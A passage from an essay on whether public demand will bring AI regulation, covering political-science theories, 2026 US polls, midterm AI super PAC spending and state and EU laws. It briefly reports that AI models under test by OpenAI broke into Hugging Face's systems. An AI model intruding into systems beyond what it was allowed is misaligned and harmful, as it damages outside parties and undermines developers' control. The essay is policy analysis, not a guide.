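Public demand for AI regulation could last longer than demand for defense spending, because the technology keeps changing. A test that was adequate for last year's models may be useless for the next ones, and frightening new abilities could raise P\* faster than legislators raise P. The thermostat model also implies that repealing a rule should revive demand, but only among people who knew the rule existed. Biden's executive order on AI was probably too obscure for many voters to notice when it was revoked. The model may fit AI badly if the issue doesn't divide the parties. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, applies it to partisan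 issues and uses other models for nonpartisan issues and slow cultural change.

### Whose opinions count?

The best-known evidence against the public-demand argument is in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about whether Americans favored a specific policy change. For each change, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

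The preferences of average citizens, the well-off and interest groups each predicted policy when considered separately. Gilens and Page then put all three into one statistical model to estimate each group's effect with the other two held constant. The estimate for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, nearly zero, while the estimates for the well-off and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence."

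Average citizens often got what they wanted, but on this account they did so because richer people wanted it too, not through independent influence. Peter Enns objected in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the two groups' views differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens (2015) replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, defending the distinction between causing a policy and merely benefiting from it. The distinction matters for AI because a public that gets its way only when richer people agree could lose its protection when those people change their minds.

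The rich and the middle agreed so often that it is very hard to tell whom politicians were following. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of both groups took the same side on 89.6% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times. The rich did somewhat better at getting new policies adopted. A change that only they favored passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for a change that only the middle favored.

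Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, tested Gilens and Page's method on simulated data. Even when Bashir gave average citizens more than half as much influence as the affluent, the method estimated their influence at essentially zero in over 20% of trials. Gilens and Page rejected this criticism, saying that the simulated data didn't match theirs.

In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*, Enns (2026) found another problem, this time in Gilens's earlier comparisons of rich and poor. Those comparisons used only policies on which the groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. Policies that the rich liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass and tended to have less support among the poor. Combining them with policies the poor liked more could therefore hide a real link between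 the poor's support and a policy's success, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. When Enns simulated a country where rich and poor had equal influence, Gilens's method showed the poor having almost none.

The views of the poor overlap too much with those of the other groups for these data to show whether the poor have influence, and Enns doesn't claim to have proved that they do. But when Enns treated the public as a whole, policy responded to it about as strongly as to business groups.

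The surveys also provide little evidence about the very rich, a group that includes the owners of AI companies. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. In an exchange with Enns, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested that influence must rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the top. Enns agreed, but said that researchers would need other evidence to measure it.

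The claim that ordinary people have no influence therefore goes beyond the evidence. But even very popular changes often fail to happen, a finding that survives all the criticism and weakens the public-demand argument. By Bashir's count, when at least 80% of middle-income Americans favored a change, it happened within four years only 47% of the time. For affluent Americans, the figure was only slightly higher, at 52%. An AI safety rule with 80% support in the polls might have better or worse odds, but its popularity alone is no reason to treat it as inevitable.

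### A few companies against millions of people

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones. For example, a safety rule might cost each of five AI developers $1 billion and be worth $30 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain about $10 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each company would have a reason to spend heavily fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon for $30, especially since they'd get the same protection by staying at home.

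Large groups can overcome this problem by offering benefits only to members, as a union might with insurance or legal help. A campaign against AI catastrophe has few such benefits to offer. AI safety groups got around the problem partly because a few committed effective altruists gave money that millions of mildly concerned people wouldn't have given.

Victims can also form a small group. The Flight 3407 families had each lost someone in the crash, and they kept going to Washington until Congress changed the law. But the victims of a future epidemic can't organize in advance because nobody knows who they will be.

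In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many. Each combination tends to produce its own kind of politics. The examples below apply Wilson's categories to AI.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits are spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: developers must pay authors whose books they used for training | Entrepreneurial politics: frontier developers must test models for dangerous abilities |
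| **Costs are spread widely** | Client politics: taxpayers subsidize data centers | Majoritarian politics: every business must tell customers when they are talking to a machine |

Most safety rules for frontier AI belong in the top right box, where laws are hard to pass because the losers have a strong reason to fight and the winners barely notice. Wilson thought such laws usually needed a political entrepreneur, someone who uses a scandal or crisis to rouse the public and put the industry on the defensive, as Ralph Nader did with cars. For AI, that person could be a senator, a scientist who leaves a leading company, or a parent whose child has died.

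AI companies can respond by arguing that the costs of regulation would fall on everyone, through slower medical research or a loss of ground to China. If voters believe this, the politics become majoritarian, because the companies no longer look like the only losers. The argument helps the industry politically, but it may also be right about some rules.

### When an industry wants regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry is more likely to want regulation than to oppose it, because the state can do things for a company that the company can't do for itself, such as keeping out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which grew out of the 1938 law that gave the American government control of airline routes. In more than thirty years, the board had not let a single new airline start flying the main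 routes.

A license for training large AI models could have a similar effect. If it cost $50 million, OpenAI would hardly notice, but a company with $60 million in the bank would have to give up. The rule might still be worth having if it prevented something terrible. But Stigler's theory predicts that the largest developers will prefer rules with high fixed costs and resist rules that give outsiders power over their releases.

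Stigler's theory does poorly as a general theory of regulation. He thought rules that really hurt an industry were exceptional, but car makers, drug companies and steamboat owners all fought safety laws. His argument fits controls on prices and market entry much better than it fits safety rules.

In a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how self-interest and sincere concern can combine to support a law. The title refers to laws in the American South that banned Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to cooperate. Politicians could give the Baptists' reasons in public while both groups helped keep the law in place.

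The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), casting people worried about catastrophe as the Baptists and executives who call for regulation as the bootleggers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, so he had a financial interest too. Such an alliance also doesn't show whether a law is good. Aircraft manufacturers wanted federal rules in 1926 because frightened customers wouldn't fly, and passengers benefited as well. When AI executives ask for regulation, as several did in September 2026, a better test than their motives is whether they still support it once it includes outside inspectors and penalties.

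Regulation can also start out serving the public and end up serving the industry, which is what people usually mean by regulatory capture. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein described a life cycle in which a new agency starts out energetic, loses public attention after its first battles, and ends up protecting the companies it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because officials talk to the companies every week but rarely to the public, and they may hope to work in the industry one day.

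AI regulators look especially vulnerable to capture, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for a frontier developer or could earn much more by joining one. But Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that critics diagnose capture too readily. A regulator may agree with a company because it has good evidence that the company is right. To establish capture, critics have to show that the industry pushed policy away from the public interest.

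### Loud votes and quiet rules

Companies have the greatest advantage when the public is paying little attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules for hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Most voters had no opinion. Legislators deferred to managers' expertise and often left the details to informal committees where business was well represented, so organized managers usually got the rules they wanted. Culpepper argued that these advantages shrink when the public starts to care, because politicians then have more to fear from voters than from lobbyists.

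AI policy involves both loud and quiet politics. A vote on whether to regulate chatbots for children is likely to be loud, but decisions about which tests a developer must run, how much computing power brings a model under the law, or what counts as a serious incident will almost certainly be quiet. A legislature can pass an AI law under close public attention and then leave the important numbers to a committee whose work only the companies can afford to follow.

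The argument that public demand will bring regulation has a weakness even if every poll shows strong support. The public can demand safety, but it can't easily demand a particular method of testing for deception, so someone else has to turn the demand into requirements. Most of the people qualified to do that will come from the industry unless universities, nonprofits or the government pay for independent experts.

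### What disasters change

A disaster can draw attention to an issue that had received little. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland called such a disaster a focusing event. It is sudden and fairly rare, it causes harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. This timing gives the industry no chance to prepare its version of events first.

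Oil spills, which came up in the argument over whether people would forget an AI disaster, have led to major legislation in some cases but not others. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. In August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required double hulls on tankers. The Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010 killed eleven workers and released far more oil, but Congress never passed a comparable law on offshore drilling safety, though regulators tightened some rules on their own authority.

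Birkland found that a disaster's effect on policy depends on who is ready to use it to argue for change. Earthquakes in the United States led to more serious discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers were organized and had proposals to offer. AI resembles earthquakes in this respect, since researchers and advocates have spent years writing proposals. But some of AI's dangers make poor focusing events because they develop gradually. For example, if a model slowly makes cyberattacks cheaper, there may be no single moment when the public notices.

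The event also influences which danger the law addresses. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide gives legislators a reason to regulate chatbots for teenagers, and they may do it well without addressing the risk of an engineered pathogen. Advocates would have to persuade them that both problems come from the same lack of oversight. In his essay, Matthew Barnett expected small failures to prepare society for large ones. This is plausible when the failures have a common cause, but much less so otherwise.

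Attention then tends to fade. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which experts worry about a problem that the public ignores, until some event alarms people and makes them confident that society can fix the problem. People then discover that the solution is expensive or would take away something they like. They get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.

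Downs thought this happened most often when the problem hurts only a minority, the arrangement that causes it benefits many other people, and the subject is no longer exciting. AI meets the first two conditions today, because relatively few people have suffered serious harm from it and more than a billion use it. It may not meet the third, since every new model gives the press something to write about. That makes a series of alarms more likely than a single one, though people could stop listening after repeated alarms without a catastrophe.

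Downs thought the agencies and programs created during the cycle's burst of enthusiasm usually outlast it and still have some effect after the public has lost interest. A brief period of alarm about AI could therefore do much more lasting good by producing an agency with a budget and legal powers than by producing a summit or a voluntary promise.

### Getting a law, and getting a good one

Public demand is most likely to produce an AI law when enough people would change their vote over the issue, or when a smaller group cares enough to keep up the pressure on everyone else's behalf. Supporters need a specific remedy, preferably a finished bill, and a legislator willing to spend time and favors on it. The companies must be divided, embarrassed or willing to accept the rules. All of this has to happen before the public loses interest or a weaker measure convinces people that the government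 has dealt with the problem. A law can pass without some of these conditions, as the first American aviation law did, but 80% support in a poll doesn't establish that any of them holds.

To be any good, the law also has to deal with the gravest danger, which may not be the one in the news. The regulator needs the staff, money and access to run its own tests, and the authority to tighten the requirements as models change, because the public may not be paying attention when that becomes necessary. The costs the law imposes should go toward safety, and not mainly protect the largest companies from competition. Outsiders such as courts, legislators and independent researchers must be able to see how well the regulator is doing, so that they can find neglect before a disaster exposes it.

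Some things that help a law pass can also make it a worse law. Fear speeds up the vote but leaves less time to ask whether the remedy fits the problem, and the 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots shows the risk. Winning over the industry removes the strongest opponent but may give the companies a larger part in writing the rules. Drafting a bill before the crisis helps, as it did with drugs in 1938, but advocates would have to do this while the public is paying little attention and the companies are strongest.

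## AI from 2023 to 2026: polls, incidents, elections and laws

Matthew Barnett made his forecast in November 2023, when AI had done little harm and hardly any law dealt with the most capable models. The public-demand argument can now be tested on AI itself, using three years of polls, incidents, elections and bills. The American evidence matters most, because all five leading frontier developers belong to American companies.

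### What Americans say they want

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too quickly, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The poll was conducted by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, which interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. The margin of error was 2.9 points.

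According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten of the same people called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Far fewer gave that rating to the usual arguments for speed: about half did for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China, which is President Trump's reason for not slowing down.

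Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published that same week, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% said yes and 9% said no.

Other pollsters asked different questions and found smaller majorities. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Even among those who said they love the technology, 57% wanted more. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Political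 Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted the government to write new rules.

Some of these questions are easy to support because respondents didn't have to say what they would give up. Hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that keeping AI under human control is unimportant. Quinnipiac did mention a trade-off, slower development, but most respondents already wanted that. When it asked separately about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Support would probably fall if a question mentioned drawbacks that voters dislike, such as delayed medical treatments or more expensive services.

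Still, all these polls point in the same direction, though the organizations that ran them have different methods and sympathies. The third step of the public-demand argument, that people who see the danger will demand protection, has held, at least in what people tell pollsters.

People agree less about which danger worries them most. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. When Navigator asked for people's top two concerns, safety and security came first at 44%, but that category combined scams and cyberattacks with AI threatening humanity. Effects on society, such as fake content and students failing to learn, tied with the economy at 35% each. A legislator could satisfy many of these people with a law against scams that does nothing about an engineered pathogen.

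Democrats are also more alarmed about AI than Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Republicans want regulation too, but Republican politicians who resist it have less to fear from their own voters than Democratic politicians do.

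### A priority for one American in five

In a December 2025 Navigator poll, 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. That share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the fastest growth of any issue Navigator tested that year. AI was then level with crime and taxes, but behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

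Opinions about AI itself changed much less. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In Navigator's surveys, support for more regulation rose by six points between December and October, while the share calling AI a top-five issue tripled. Most likely, many people who were already uneasy about AI decided during 2026 that the government should deal with it. Politicians have more reason to notice AI's growing importance to the public than the small rise in support for regulation.

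AI started as a very low priority for voters, though. In September, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had just lost a race for Congress, launched an AI organization. A poll commissioned for it surveyed 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of them thought AI was moving too fast, and that voters of both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide its future. But AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. Bores campaigns for AI regulation, so his side had reason to hope it would rank higher.

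The two polls are compatible. If everyone picks five issues from a list of 13, the average issue gets 38%, so an issue chosen by 21% could easily finish last. A fifth of the country is still a lot of people, and some laws have passed because a much smaller group cared intensely. But picking AI as one of five priorities takes much less concern than changing one's vote over it.

Voters who do care about AI also have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% said neither party would do a good job. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of the issue. When voters see no difference between the parties, neither party gains much by acting. That could change quickly if one party made AI a central issue, and the low trust in both suggests that either still could.

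### Opinion in other countries

Britons have become more worried about AI too, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five aren't fans of the big AI companies.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the widest comparison, a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each national sample had at least 2,000 people, with quotas for age, gender and education so that it would resemble the country's population. Respondents in all seven countries agreed, on average, that AI requires regulation. Agreement was strongest in China, Britain and the United States, and weakest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India.

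People who saw AI as risky or knew more about it supported regulation more strongly. Political ideology and trust in government made no difference. This favors the public-demand argument, because it suggests that demand follows perceived danger, much as Barnett expected, and that people needn't trust their government to want it to act.

### Whom people want in charge

People who want AI regulated may still disagree about who should regulate it. Lundgren and Tallberg studied these preferences with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for governing AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national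 or international.

Safety mattered most. Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that put innovation first, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference, because the two proposals in a pair would often have had the same aim, leaving people to choose on other grounds. If the researchers assigned the aims at random, half the pairs would have had different aims, and safety would have won roughly 62% of those.

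The preference for government over company rule was only about a quarter as large, around three points. By the same arithmetic, respondents would have chosen government over the companies by about 53 to 47 when a pair offered both. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the companies. For AI in the workplace, respondents had no clear preference overall.

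So people care much more about what the rules are for than about who writes them. This weakens the idea that the public insists on government control, at least outside the richer countries and China. People may still be unhappy with self-regulation as it exists, because the experiment described companies making rules that put safety first, and they may doubt that real companies would do so. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The experiment also left out the gravest cases, such as a model that could help make a pathogen, where people may well want public control more strongly.

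Americans seem to want neither companies nor the government to govern AI alone. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organization RAND. Respondents first rated, on a ten-point scale, how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. 48% answered 10, and 78% gave at least a 6.

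Respondents were then asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. They could pick one answer from a list that included the American government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership and a foreign government. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the American government had moderate support.

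People who thought oversight was more important were warier of companies. Each extra point on the importance scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership, instead of "none of the above", by about 23%, and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. In the same survey, 72% gave American leadership in AI a 6 or higher, so many Americans apparently want their country to lead in AI but would still accept a body that includes other countries.

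The question didn't distinguish between operating an AI system and overseeing it. Someone might trust Google to run its own data centers and still want an outsider to inspect them. Navigator asked more directly whom people trusted to regulate AI, and let them choose up to three answers. Independent experts outside both government and the industry came first with 48%. A new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, AI companies and an international organization got 21% each, and 17% of people trusted none of them.

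In the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 74% wanted a government agency to regulate AI, more than twice the share who chose one in Navigator's poll. People readily approve of an agency when it is the only option mentioned, but many prefer outside experts when those are also listed. All such numbers therefore depend on the options a poll offers.

However, the public's favorite choice to govern AI, independent experts, can't stop a release on their own authority. A company can also refuse them access to its models unless a law requires it. Experts therefore depend on politicians to give them these powers, and 39% of Americans don't trust politicians of either party with AI.

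### Two alarms in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Two months later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

The break-in comes close to what Thomas Birkland called a focusing event. An AI system acted against the interests of people outside the company that built it, which is the kind of danger that most worries safety researchers, and society survived and could learn from it. That supports the first step of the public-demand argument, that AI will fail in small ways before it fails in large ones. A resignation, by contrast, harms nobody, so it can only make a warning more credible, and the public still has to judge whether the person who resigned is right.

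By September, warnings about AI were prominent. Quinnipiac introduced its poll by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and YouGov conducted its British survey after what it called a series of warnings in a single week. The Associated Press reported in October that even leaders of the companies building frontier models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would ban AI systems far more capable than people and those with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Trump opposed any slowdown. By early December Congress had passed neither the ban nor any milder requirement for frontier developers.

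The rise in public concern fits the timing of the two events only loosely. Navigator's first reading after the break-in, in August, was four points higher than the one from the previous December. It rose another ten points in September and October, when the warnings were multiplying and candidates were also arguing about data centers in the midterm campaign. None of the surveys included a question about why AI had become more important to people. The break-in seems to have mattered more to people who already followed AI than to the general public.

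Even so, concern was still rising three months after the break-in, although Marius Hobbhahn's scenario had predicted that the public would forget. Stefan Schubert's objection to that scenario looks right so far. It's too early to tell whether the concern will last, because in the cycle Anthony Downs described, concern usually takes longer than three months to fade.

### The midterm elections

AI companies and their investors tried to influence who would write the rules, mostly through super PACs. These political committees can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

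Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit behind it, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Both networks have one arm for each party.

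Supporters and opponents of regulation had similar amounts of money, and supporters were slightly ahead for a time, although Mancur Olson's theory suggests that opponents would have far more. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June the light-regulation groups had spent $22 million and the pro-safety groups nearly $28 million. One of the largest donors on the pro-safety side was Anthropic, a frontier developer, so this spending isn't an example of the general public overcoming its difficulty in organizing. If Anthropic changed its position, much of that money could disappear.

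The largest fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent in the primaries.

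Bores's loss to Micah Lasher is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation, although it looked like a victory for Leading the Future. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted regulation could choose either man, and the larger share of the AI money had supported Bores. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." But the $8 million of attack ads might discourage other state legislators from writing AI bills, whether or not the ads changed the outcome.

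The networks' overall records are no easier to interpret. CNBC reported during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won and one had lost, with two races still to come. Public First's nonprofit had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Persuading voters can't fully explain both records. A super PAC can also build a strong record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, which earns it some gratitude in Congress.

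*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which it backed the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White's separate tracker, *Election results*, counts a general-election race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning to one side.

By that standard, the crypto and AI industries together did badly in November. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that they lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

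Most of that $250 million came from crypto, though, as Grigera Naón (2026) shows in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. The crypto industry's three biggest general-election defeats accounted for $58.6 million. The AI groups largely avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes them changing tactics in response to hostility from both parties. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline."

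The election also favored Democrats, who won control of Congress. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for opposing AI regulation, Republicans supported by Public First should have done noticeably better than those supported by Leading the Future, and there is little sign that they did. The simplest explanation for the losses is that it was a bad year for Republicans. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare candidates with AI money to similar candidates without it, but too few close races had much AI money to do this well.

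Data centers complicate the result further. On the same night, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping some Democrats win, and *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* (Steinhorn, 2026) notes that the next governor of Texas has promised a moratorium on new data centers. Data centers can raise electricity bills and use up water, so a voter can object to them without having any opinion about whether AI might escape human control.

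The ballot measures are still the clearest example of public demand in the AI record. Voters could see the harm, had a specific remedy and could impose it directly, with little need for politicians. They have none of those advantages on frontier safety. Stopping a data center may slow AI's growth a little, but it doesn't make anyone test the models running in other data centers.

Both industries' defeats may change how politicians behave even if AI decided few races. Much of a super PAC's influence comes from politicians' fear that it will spend against them if they oppose it, and that fear depends on the super PAC winning races. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future, which had started with about $100 million, finished the campaign with just over $20 million.

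### What became of the laws

The table lists the measures that attracted the most attention, in order of their outcome.

| Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test for catastrophic dangers and take reasonable care to prevent them | The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September |
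| A ten-year freeze on state AI laws, in the federal budget bill | The House passed it in May 2025, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July |
| California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| A second attempt to limit state AI laws, through the annual defense bill | Republican leaders dropped it in December 2025 |
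| New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims to SB 53 | The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes |
| The EU's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI | An amendment postponed them in July 2026 |
| The federal Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it |

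SB 1047 is the strongest reason for pessimism about the fourth step, from demand to law. Both houses of the California legislature passed it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other members of Congress from the state, while Anthropic gave the final version cautious support. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than their use, and that it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. That same month he signed several narrower AI bills, including some on deepfakes in elections, which suggests he was willing to regulate harms that voters could already see but not yet catastrophic ones.

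Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, built the second around disclosure after an expert group appointed by Newsom recommended more transparency. SB 53 required less of developers, which helps explain why it became law. In New York, Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Both state governments did respond, but with milder laws than their legislatures had first approved.

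Senate support for state AI laws was weaker than the 99–1 vote suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the effort to freeze those laws, negotiated a weaker freeze with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she then backed out, saying it would leave children and artists unprotected. Once the measure was certain to fail, nearly every senator, including Cruz, voted to remove it. The vote shows that few senators wanted to be on record as stopping states from protecting children, but it is much weaker evidence of what they thought of laws on frontier models.

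A second attempt at preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, failed that winter. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, attributes both failures to bipartisan opposition. Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal state laws, but lawsuits may deter states from passing more. In November 2026, Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national set of AI rules.

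As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a frontier developer to test a model before releasing it, and the government's own tests remain voluntary. Democrats will control both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027, and Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for that Congress. But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even with strong support from Democratic voters, a federal law will therefore probably need Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

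Europe regulated earlier, but has since delayed part of its law. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 and 12 months, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover particular uses of AI, such as deciding whom to hire or give a loan to, and are separate from the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The postponement went against public opinion. Of the approaches that Lundgren and Tallberg compared, the EU's was closest to what people in the seven countries they studied wanted, and the American one was the furthest away, even for Americans.

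### How well the argument has held up

Major AI laws came before public concern rose sharply, which is the opposite of what one would expect if mass demand were the main cause of regulation. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Governors Newsom and Hochul signed the two strongest American laws on frontier AI in 2025, and at the end of that year only 7% of Americans considered AI a top-five issue. In 2026, as public concern tripled, Congress passed no safety law for frontier developers and the EU delayed some of its rules.

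The existing laws passed more because of legislators like Wiener and Bores, and the advocates and scientists who helped them, than because of public opinion. James Q. Wilson thought such laws needed political entrepreneurs of this kind. Public opinion probably still helped. A legislator who sponsors an AI safety bill knows that few voters will object, and senators who vote to protect state laws know that voters dislike technology companies. But this only makes it easier for politicians to act and puts little pressure on them to do so. A governor or president who prefers not to act can ignore it with little political risk.

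Barnett can fairly reply that 2026 is too early to judge a forecast that runs to 2035. Congress often takes months to respond to an alarm even when a bill is ready, and the midterm winners haven't taken their seats. The response has been quick by historical standards. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, just over two and a half years after Altman told a Senate committee that AI needed regulation, whereas steamboats and cars killed people for decades before Congress acted. Navigator's surveys also showed public concern rising faster in the autumn of 2026 than at any earlier point that year.

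But speed has to be judged against how fast the technology is changing. When Altman testified in 2023, the leading models were chatbots. By the time SB 53 had been in force for six months, models under test were breaking into another company's systems. The law already applied to their developer, OpenAI, which is based in California, but the precautions that mattered in July 2026 were the ones OpenAI had chosen for itself. SB 53 is mostly about disclosure, and one incident can't show whether such a law reduces danger over time. The fifth step of the argument, from having rules to being safer, is still the least tested.

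## The case that developers carry the primary obligation

Cases like the Hugging Face break-in suggest that developers have the primary obligation to make AI safe. "Primary" means that developers must act first, without waiting for instructions, and that a government's failure to regulate doesn't excuse them. Others can have obligations too. The claim is about who must work to prevent harm, so it leaves open who should set the limits, check the work and pay for any harm that occurs.

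### Creating the danger and profiting from it

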